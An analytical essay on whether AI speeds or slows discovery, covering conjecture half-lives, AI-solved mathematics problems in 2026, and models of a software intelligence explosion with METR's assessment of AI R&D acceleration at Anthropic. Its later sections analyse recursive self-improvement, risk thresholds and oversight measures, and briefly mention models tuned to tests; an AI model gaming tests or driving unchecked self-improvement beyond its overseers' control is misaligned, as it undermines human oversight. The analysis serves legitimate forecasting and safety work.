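In *Could AI slow science?*, Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) think AI could hold science back even if it helps individual scientists. The number of papers rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, in their view, has been constant or slowing. Like Chu and Evans, they suspect that new ideas get lost among too many papers. If so, using AI to write more papers would not speed up progress, because the number of papers is not what limits it.

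They also expect AI to spread mistakes, because many scientists lack the training to use it well. Even before language models, reviewers found errors from the misuse of machine learning in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. A more fundamental worry is that accurate predictions could lead scientists to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers once predicted the planets' positions very well using a model that put the Earth at the centre of the universe, adding small circles to the orbits whenever the predictions failed. AI could make that kind of repair easy in any field. In one experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan cite, a model trained on ten million orbits predicted them accurately but hadn't learned the law of gravity.

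Finally, solving problems can drive people away from a subject. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that students stopped entering the field, although many interesting questions remained. Few people could follow his proofs, and there seemed to be little credit left to win. If AI solves a field's famous problems in the same way, soon nobody may understand the field well enough to pose new ones.

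A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the essay answers a different claim from the one it opens with. People who promise a century of progress in a decade are thinking of future AI that differs greatly from the language models of July 2025. The objection is strong because several of the problems in the essay depend on humans remaining in charge of each step. Scientists miss new ideas because they have limited time to read, but an AI doing research could read every paper in its field. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that AI could help find errors and reproduce results.

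The objection is weaker for mistaken theories, since an AI trained only to predict could keep adding circles to a wrong theory, as the old astronomers did. AI research is partly protected from this because developers can test whether a new method produces a better model even if nobody knows why it works. Losing human understanding might then do little to slow AI progress, but it would leave people less able to judge what the machines were doing.

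## Did the old pace hold once AI began solving open problems?

Mathematics is a good field for testing whether the problems themselves set the pace of discovery. The dates when its well-known open questions were posed are on record, as are the dates when any of them were settled. Other mathematicians can check a proof, and a computer can check every step if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. Hardly any of the work needs a laboratory, so experiments rarely delay it. AI joined in on a large scale in 2026 and the pace changed enormously, though it should have stayed the same if it had depended on the problems alone.

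### A half-life of 117 years

AI Impacts, the group that looked for sudden jumps in technology, had already measured how quickly people settle conjectures (statements that mathematicians suspect are true but haven't proved). In 2014 its researchers collected conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was settled. They updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives the resulting half-life as 117 years, meaning that half of such conjectures are still open that long after being posed, and a quarter are still open after 234 years.

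AI Impacts estimated how long conjectures take to settle with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Averaging the solved cases would have given too short a time, because it leaves out every conjecture that is still open. For example, if mathematicians had settled two of five conjectures, after 20 and 60 years, and the other three were still open after 40, 100 and 150 years, the average would include only the first two.

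1. At 20 years, all five are under observation and one falls, so the share still open drops to 4/5, or 80 percent.
2. The conjecture that is only 40 years old then leaves the calculation, since nobody knows whether it will last to 60.
3. At 60 years, three are left and one falls. The share still open drops to 80 percent × 2/3, or 53 percent.

The two solved conjectures took 40 years on average, but more than half of the conjectures on this list should last longer than 60.

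An exponential curve fitted the real data closely, which means a conjecture has the same chance of being resolved every year, whatever its age, at about 0.6 percent (ln 2 / 117). This is a little surprising, because a conjecture in its second century usually has far more mathematicians alive to work on it than it had in its first decade. Perhaps the surviving conjectures were harder, or perhaps the extra mathematicians worked on other things.

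The half-life is a rough estimate. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved and remember recent ones that somebody did, and both would make the estimate too short. But a conjecture may become famous because it is hard to prove, which would make the estimate too long for conjectures in general. The last hundred years of the curve are also based on few data points.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

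djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than fell in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

At most 31 problems were solved in 34 years, or about 0.9 a year, while 32 were solved in six months, a rate of 64 a year. That is at least 70 times the old average and 16 times the rate in the best year, when four were solved. Chance could explain that year, because a Poisson process averaging one event a year has about an even chance of producing at least one year with four in 34 years, but it can't explain 32 in six months. If 68 of 100 problems remain unsolved after six months and the pace continues, their half-life is just under eleven months.

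The most famous problem on any such list was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude in November 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the formal proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and establishes a stronger result, the generalized Riemann hypothesis. By AI Impacts' curve, 37 percent of conjectures should still be open after 167 years, so it was not unusual for this one to last that long.

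### How much depends on the list

A ranking by mentions favours problems on which somebody is already making progress, because mathematicians tend to write more about those. Some of the 32 might therefore have been solved fairly soon anyway. Other lists give very different rates.

The most exclusive list of open problems is the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them by the start of 2026. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts two more solved that year with the help of AI, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The rate rose roughly 50-fold, from one in 26 years to two in one year, but three solutions are too few to put much weight on that figure.

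Problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős show how misleading a count of solved problems can be. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on a website between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before the wave of AI results. That is 67 a year, slightly faster than the recent rate on djbinder's list. But many of the Erdős problems were obscure, and mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier without anyone updating their status. If there are enough neglected problems, the count can rise at almost any rate once people start paying attention to them.

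It therefore matters whether AI mainly solved the less important problems. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) gives djbinder's figures for a longer list, the top 300, of which 95 were solved during 2026. That is 32 percent, the same share as in the top 100, although the periods differ slightly. Well-known problems were evidently not much less likely to be solved than less-known ones. People working without AI solved seven of the 95. At AI Impacts' rate, fewer than two problems on a list of 300 would be solved each year, so there is no sign that mathematicians working without AI had slowed down.

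A list of problems fixed in advance would avoid much of this difficulty. The research group Epoch AI made one with the help of mathematicians, who judged how significant each problem was. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says the list should supply a "denominator", the total number of problems to compare the successes against. According to a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI, AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems by early August, mostly the less interesting ones. That was two months before the largest batch of AI results.

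### Nine attempts in ten failed

In August, OpenAI published ten results, each on a problem that had seen no real progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI closely, pointed out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had tried. Its success rate could be 50% or 1%, depending on whether it tried twenty problems in total or a thousand.

OpenAI did give such a number with a much larger release on 6 October. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from about 4,000 problems attempted. The model produced something worth publishing on about 9 percent of them. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI describes 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 6 percent of those attempted.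 Another 27 percent solve special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 percent of the 372. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

Even with a 6 percent success rate, each result was inexpensive to produce. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's top subscription service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the price of that computing at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each result took about 32 hours of computing in total, at a cost of between $1,000 and $11,000. The higher figure is about what a university pays a mathematician for a month or two. These estimates leave out the cost of building the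 model, and its best-known result took more computing than the average. Still, the number of results per dollar of running costs must have risen steeply in this kind of mathematics.

Most of the AI results were proofs rather than counterexamples. Among djbinder's top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that 78 of the 372 in OpenAI's release were counterexamples, also about a fifth. Many people had supposed that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, because one is enough to refute a general claim and a machine can search through candidates much faster than a person can.

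### Were the problems really that hard?

The problems AI solved in 2026 had not become any easier since 2016, but AI was now working on them. At least in mathematics, then, the steady rate of discovery under human effort depended partly on the problems and partly on how many people tried, how much each of them knew and how long they could keep at it. This counts directly against Thorstad's view that problems are just as hard whoever works on them. It doesn't refute the idea that discovery gets harder as a field advances, because the problems AI failed to solve may be much harder than the ones it solved.

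The proofs also hint at what had been holding people back. Epoch AI wrote that, as of July 2026, even the most impressive AI results applied known techniques. If so, the techniques were available, but nobody had combined them. The burden of knowledge would explain that well, since no mathematician can learn every branch of the subject. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) quotes Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. He was stunned to find it in two of OpenAI's solutions to seemingly unrelated problems. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years".

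AI systems may do more than recombine old methods. In *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, the computer scientist Sahai (2026) says that the systems he has used already produce beautiful new ideas. New ideas are also hard to distinguish from new combinations of old ones. Leech and colleagues describe how OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, partly by making two existing methods compatible, which nobody had managed before.

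Lack of effort could also be part of the explanation. Academics risk their careers if they spend years on a famous conjecture and fail, but a model can try 4,000 problems and fail at nine tenths of them without harming anyone's career. We can't separate this from the burden of knowledge using the 2026 results, because AI removed both obstacles at once.

### A new pace or a cleared backlog?

A sudden rise in the number of problems solved each year may be temporary. Suppose mathematicians keep a list of 100 important open problems, and every year they solve one and add one. Then AI solves 60 in its first year but can't solve the other 40. If it solves each new problem as soon as someone poses it, and gets no better at the remaining 40, the rate drops from 60 a year back to one, even though new problems spend far less time on the list than they used to.

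In the long run, the pace depends on how fast good new problems appear. Tao (2026) wrote in September that AI was mining fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", and he worried that they might become scarce. He argues that this could happen even though mathematicians can ask infinitely many questions, just as a country surrounded by ocean can run short of drinking water. Anyone can ask for some very distant digit of pi, for example, but working it out would teach nobody anything. Valuable problems are neither too easy nor hopeless with known methods, and their solutions reveal something beyond the answer itself.

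There is already some evidence that solving one problem helps solve others, which wouldn't happen if the open problems were purely a backlog of separate ones. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week, human researchers had adapted the counterexample's main technique to disprove another major conjecture. Some of the October results also depend on each other. One shows that no general procedure can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions, and its proof uses two other results from the same release.

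Better models will also bring more of the old problems within reach. OpenAI's October release proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge had a proof of the full hypothesis about six weeks later. So the backlog may not be close to empty, and rapid solutions could continue for several more years before a shortage of questions matters. The pace after that depends on whether AI gets as good at asking questions as it has become at answering them. The mathematician Nicholas Williams, also quoted in *Proofs and Prompts*, points out that working out good conjectures has always been part of the job. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants mathematicians to decide what they want mathematics to become instead of passively asking what will happen to it. If people keep that role, their judgement could set the pace.

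### Solved but not understood

Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists raised a different objection in a September 2026 declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Collas (2026) had made the point more strongly a month earlier in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calling theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its product.

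The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case. Alpöge tried to get Claude to write it out for human readers and ended up with more than 250,000 pages, so he published only the Lean code. A person who read 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish it in written form. Mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true and can rely on everything that follows from it, but hardly anyone could explain why it is true. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument a great deal, probably soon.

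This difficulty also affects measures of progress in other sciences. Mathematics sped up at least 70-fold if progress means the number of problems solved. Nobody has measured how much faster mathematicians' understanding is growing, but the increase is certainly much smaller so far, because people can't read hundreds of difficult papers in a few weeks. For most of history, a solved problem was a fair sign of new understanding, but AI has made that sign less reliable.

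How much this matters for the pace of discovery depends on whether people or AIs do the next piece of work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the October papers once they understood them. Until then, people can't build on them. An AI might be able to use a proof that no human has read, in which case human understanding would no longer limit the pace. Aaronson sees that possibility too, but he would rather keep people at the centre of the work.

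### Physics and the wait for evidence

AI's best-known results in physics during 2026 were largely mathematical. Physicists calculate how particles interact by adding finer and finer corrections. They classify these by the number of loops in a diagram, and each extra loop makes the calculation much harder. Anthropic's models completed a nine-loop calculation. A writer on Planet Musings, a site that collects scientists' blogs, says this surprised the experts but was "in a sense" a mathematics problem and gave no fundamental new insight into physics. The Navier–Stokes results are similar. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University showed that the equations can break down even when no outside force acts on the fluid, but this result about the equations leaves turbulence in real fluids largely unexplained.

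Experimental sciences often advance when somebody invents a new way to observe things. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026), a mathematician who has spent a decade talking to biologists, says that new tools cause whole fields of biology to appear and die within a few years. His examples include the gene-editing method CRISPR and cryo-electron microscopy, which produces images of frozen molecules. Reasoning about the older data would not have replaced these tools. He also notes that the new instruments produce data that biologists lack the mathematics to interpret, so faster mathematics could still speed up biology wherever the measurements already exist.

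IceCube, the neutrino observatory in Antarctica, made its first detections 25 years after Halzen's proposal. Suppose that half of that time had gone into calculation and design, which is probably generous, and that AI had cut that half to nothing. Drilling the ice, installing the sensors and collecting the data would still have taken twelve and a half years, so the discovery would have come twice as fast rather than 70 times as fast.

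Some problems in fundamental physics do look more like those in mathematics. For example, theorists trying to explain the accelerating expansion of the universe already have a good deal of data. If the explanation is an untried combination of known ideas, AI might find it quickly. But no computer can certify a theory of the universe the way Lean certifies a proof. Many theories can fit the same data, so physicists need a testable prediction to choose between them. Even the prizewinning predictions in Schindler's sample were typically confirmed only decades later.

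## Can AI research speed itself up despite diminishing returns?

AI researchers run nearly all their experiments on computers, so they don't have to wait for new instruments the way cosmologists wait for telescopes. Unlike a theorem or a star survey, an advance in AI also produces a better researcher. AI research will probably keep getting harder, as research on chips and crops has, but it could still speed up if each improvement in AI adds more to the research effort than the next improvement requires.

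Most of the debate is about software, meaning everything in an AI system except the hardware, including training methods, data and the tools around the model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI could do all of this research while the number of chips stayed the same. In its simplest example, one AI writes one paper a month, and after two months its two papers have made the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months for it. The one after that takes eighteen papers, which four AIs write in four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, so progress speeds up even though the second doubling took more research than the first.

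### When the loop accelerates

The growth law for human science gives the general condition under which AI research can speed itself up despite diminishing returns. Let A be the level of AI software, scaled so that doubling A doubles the research done on the same chips. The chips might run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number of better ones.

1. The law says that the growth rate of A is θ × S^λ × A^(-β), where S is research input.
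2. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, S is proportional to A.
3. Putting A in place of S gives θ × A^λ × A^(-β), so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ-β).
4. Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ-β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β-λ) times as long as the last.

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if β is greater. The table shows how long the doublings take in each case if the first takes 12 months.

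| Months needed for | λ-β = 0.25 | λ-β = 0 | λ-β = -0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Fifth doubling | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Tenth doubling | 2.5 | 12 | 57 |
| All ten | 62 | 120 | 295 |

In the first case, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the one before. The times add up to 12/(1 - 0.84), or about 75 months, by which point A is infinite. In the last case, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. Progress slows, as it does in Chollet's model, but it never reaches a ceiling, and software becomes a thousand times better in about 25 years.

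In the accelerating case, the fortieth doubling would take about ten hours and leave the software a trillion times as efficient as at the start. Real software could not improve without limit, because a chip can do only so many operations a second and any task needs some minimum number of them. As software approached that minimum, further research would achieve less and less. In the growth law, β would rise above λ, and the acceleration would end.

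How much AI can improve before it reaches a limit depends on how far away that limit is. Forethought doubts that the limit lies just above the first AI able to do all AI research. Humans are unlikely to be the most intelligent beings possible, and training such an AI would probably take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up. The difference in computation suggests that training could become much more efficient, but it doesn't show by how much.

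We can't tell from the twentieth-century record which case applies, because β differs so much between fields, so a forecast needs an estimate of β for AI software itself. If λ is 1, the American economy's β of about 3 would make each doubling take four times as long as the last, while the β of 0.2 for computer chips would make each take only 0.57 times as long.

### What the past pace of software suggests

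Forethought's estimates use r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If research input grows exponentially, r equals λ/β, so an r above 1 means λ is greater than β.

The ratio shows whether progress would accelerate but not how quickly. Suppose r is 1.4 and the first doubling takes a year. If λ is 1, the model reaches infinity after about five and a half years. If AI researchers often duplicate each other's work, so that λ is 0.5, it takes more than ten and a half years.

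The figure of 1.4 is Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a program to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of researchers in the field. It made similar estimates for other kinds of software, and Forethought added a rough one for algorithms in general.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
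|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

All but one of these figures are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data don't rule out a slowdown. The last figure is the weakest. Forethought divided a typical improvement of 28 percent a year by 7 percent, the approximate growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. In the underlying data, nearly half of the algorithm families had barely improved in decades.

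Large language models matter most here, but Forethought had only a preliminary analysis of them by Epoch AI, which suggested that r was at least as high as for image recognition. Forethought then raised its estimate for two reasons. Better ways of using a finished model multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. New abilities might double it again, since the measurements count only savings in the computing power needed to do what AI could already do. Forethought's best guess was that r is between 1 and 4. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they are based more on judgement than measurement, and without them the case for acceleration is much less clear.

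An r of 4 would not be unusual for computing. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computer hardware and 5 for graphics processors, and the β of 0.2 for transistors also implies an r of 5.

Even an r below 1 could bring a year of very fast progress. If the first doubling after full automation took one month and r was 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in ten months before progress became much slower. With an r of 3, the same four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Forethought's one-month starting point is a guess about how much a sudden abundance of AI researchers would help.

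Algorithmic progress was already fast before AI did much of the research. According to estimates that Forethought collected, the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of given quality has halved every 3.6 months since late 2021, though cheaper chips and lower profit margins account for some of that. Forethought settled on an estimate that algorithmic progress doubles efficiency every six months, or quadruples it every year. Ho and colleagues later estimated a gain of about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025).

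Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had contributed more to recent gains in AI than computing power had. That makes a software feedback loop more plausible, because better software can produce much of the progress. But fast progress doesn't show that λ exceeds β, because the effort behind it was also growing quickly. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

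### Can researchers do without more chips?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The historical estimates count only researchers as the input, but they cover years when computing power was growing very quickly. Some of the progress they attribute to researchers may therefore have come from more and larger experiments. *State of play of AI progress* makes this objection and argues that progress has followed the growth in computing power too closely for AI research to sustain itself.

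How much this matters depends on how easily researchers can replace computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Let L be the amount of research labour and C the computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. If total research effort is

√(L × C)

the elasticity is 1, and a hundredfold increase in labour with the same chips raises effort tenfold. If it is instead

2 / (1/L + 1/C)

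the elasticity is 0.5, and a hundredfold increase in labour raises effort only 1.98-fold. Even infinitely many researchers couldn't do more than double it, because they would all be waiting for results.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the balance between the two changed as their relative prices changed. In their basic model, researchers and computing power were good substitutes. Their second model took into account that the best AI systems were growing, so experiments at that scale needed more and more computing power. In that model, the two were complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

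The study covers only four companies and ten years, which is too little data to settle which model is right. According to the study, the answer depends on whether small experiments are good enough. If they are, better software solves much of the problem by letting the same chips run more of them. Labour and the number of experiments would then both grow in proportion to A, and λ would still only have to exceed β. But if useful experiments have to be as large as the best models, their number may not grow at all. With the square-root formula, research effort would then grow only as fast as √A, and λ would have to be more than twice β.

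There is some evidence that small experiments can be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. Forethought adds that AI researchers could plan experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the result is clear, and focus on improvements that need little computing power, such as better tools around a model.

Training time could also slow the loop, since the largest models take months to train. Forethought argues that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they can train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. It is less certain that they could keep shortening training, because each model would also have to improve substantially on the last.

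Forethought also concedes that growing computing power may keep supplying easy discoveries. Some methods work only on very large models, so each time companies build bigger computers, researchers can look for methods that nobody could have tested before, much as they can in a newly opened field. If the number of chips stopped growing, the supply of new methods to test would stop growing too, and easy discoveries would run out faster than the historical data suggest.

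To account for hardware staying fixed, Forethought lowered its best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2, a range that includes both acceleration (r above 1) and slowdown (r below 1). It still considered a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely", but said that nobody could be confident either way. In practice, companies will keep buying chips, which makes acceleration more likely than it would be with fixed hardware.

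### A quarter of the work is not a quarter more speed

By late 2026, AI was doing a good deal of the research at the leading companies. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic got the figure by having its own models rate the work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents three things the public should be able to follow: AI's share of research, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

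Claude's share of research work doesn't show how much faster the research is going. Suppose people do 74 units of research a month, as they always have, and Claude adds 26. Claude's share is 26 percent, and total output has risen by 35 percent. But if Claude's 26 units are jobs that were never worth an engineer's time, progress has hardly changed. The share can also understate the speedup, because Claude helps with much of the work that people lead, and the 26 percent doesn't include that help.

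The share of code written by AI is even less informative. If a researcher spends 30 percent of the week writing code, an AI that writes all of it instantly makes that researcher only 1.43 times as fast (1/0.7). The researcher still has to choose experiments, wait for them and interpret the results. AI also makes code so easy to produce that people ask for more of it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought an eightfold rise in its code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

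Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Claude wrote a "large majority" of the company's new code, but Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code too, yet it had found no significant speed-up in its progress. In an interview the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile. The October report is better evidence than an interview remark because it drew on an internal index of capabilities over time, but the field moves fast enough that the situation could have changed within a month.

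AI is still weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people when someone has specified the experiment, but large gaps remain in its choice of goals. The gap may be narrowing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude chose a next step at least as good as the human researcher's in 51 percent of cases in November 2025 and 64 percent the following April.

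Choosing one good step is easier than running a project. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (*Our latest work*). In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. People still have to make up for these weaknesses, so research input doesn't yet grow in proportion to A the way it does in the simple model.

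### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence about speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's conclusion that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

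The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggested that earlier scores for Anthropic's models might have been too low, or that the company tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did.

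Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of 2, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Anthropic had set a factor of 2 as a threshold for taking extra precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

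The result applies mainly to tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures and found it on three, all of which focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth gave models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, and progress on it had continued at a steady rate. Companies had trained less heavily for that kind of test, but there were also too few early results to rule out a change in pace.

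### What caused the speed-up?

AI progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. The best score on Epoch AI's index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time that companies started training models to reason through problems at length. Nearly all of METR's comparison period, which began in March 2024, came after that change, so the doubling at Anthropic is an additional acceleration. But the earlier speedup shows that one good idea about training can nearly double the pace by itself.

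METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

If AI did double the pace, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result:

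1. Capabilities come from both software and training compute. If only software sped up, it had to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Software improvements come from labour and experiments. With the square-root formula, research labour had to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so labour has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months, the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

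Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own estimate. This agreement is limited evidence because both figures are uncertain. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it gave little weight to a staff survey, partly because its own research had shown how badly people judge such things. Cotra's estimate depends on assuming that labour and computing power matter equally, and she says it could be substantially higher or lower.

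Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes AI's share. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but experiments are a separate use. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has good reason to give them more computing power. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

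and concludes that AI's labour accounts for less than half of the acceleration. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If labour and computing power for experiments rose by the same factor, labour would account for 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applied to METR's 80 percent, that leaves 44 percent for AI.

This disagreement also affects the argument about bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling rules out the strictest version, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. In the formula with an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour alone could at most double the speed of software research, but Cotra's calculation suggests that it sped up two- to threefold. Davidson assumes, however, that only labour accelerated. If Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power, the strict formula could still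 fit that speed-up. METR had planned to check how the company split its computing power between safety research and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the exercise partway through. The public figures therefore don't settle whether the strictest version is wrong.

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI adds research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better AI. In the growth law, if research labour grows as A^k instead of in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(kλ-β), and progress accelerates when kλ is greater than β. Davidson's views have changed most on the first stage, because a moderate improvement in AI seems to have added a great deal of labour. That would put k above 1, at least while AI is taking over tasks that only people could do before. Once AI has taken over all of those tasks, it can no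 longer add labour in this way.

The second stage is how much extra labour adds to total effort. Here, Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is less reassured by that possibility and stresses METR's finding that no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns had yet appeared. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for AI improving AI.) METR's finding is good evidence about the coming months but weaker evidence about what would happen after a hundredfold increase in labour, because the two formulas for research effort differ most when labour is far more abundant than computing power.

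A single doubling of the pace could happen whether or not the acceleration condition is met, because in the growth law any large rise in research input speeds up progress for a while, even when β is much greater than λ. If Anthropic's models keep improving but the pace stays at about twice the old rate, the feedback loop is too weak to accelerate progress, even with the help of new chips. If the pace rises to three or four times the old rate while computing power for training and experiments grows no faster than before, it will be much harder to argue that diminishing returns are preventing acceleration.
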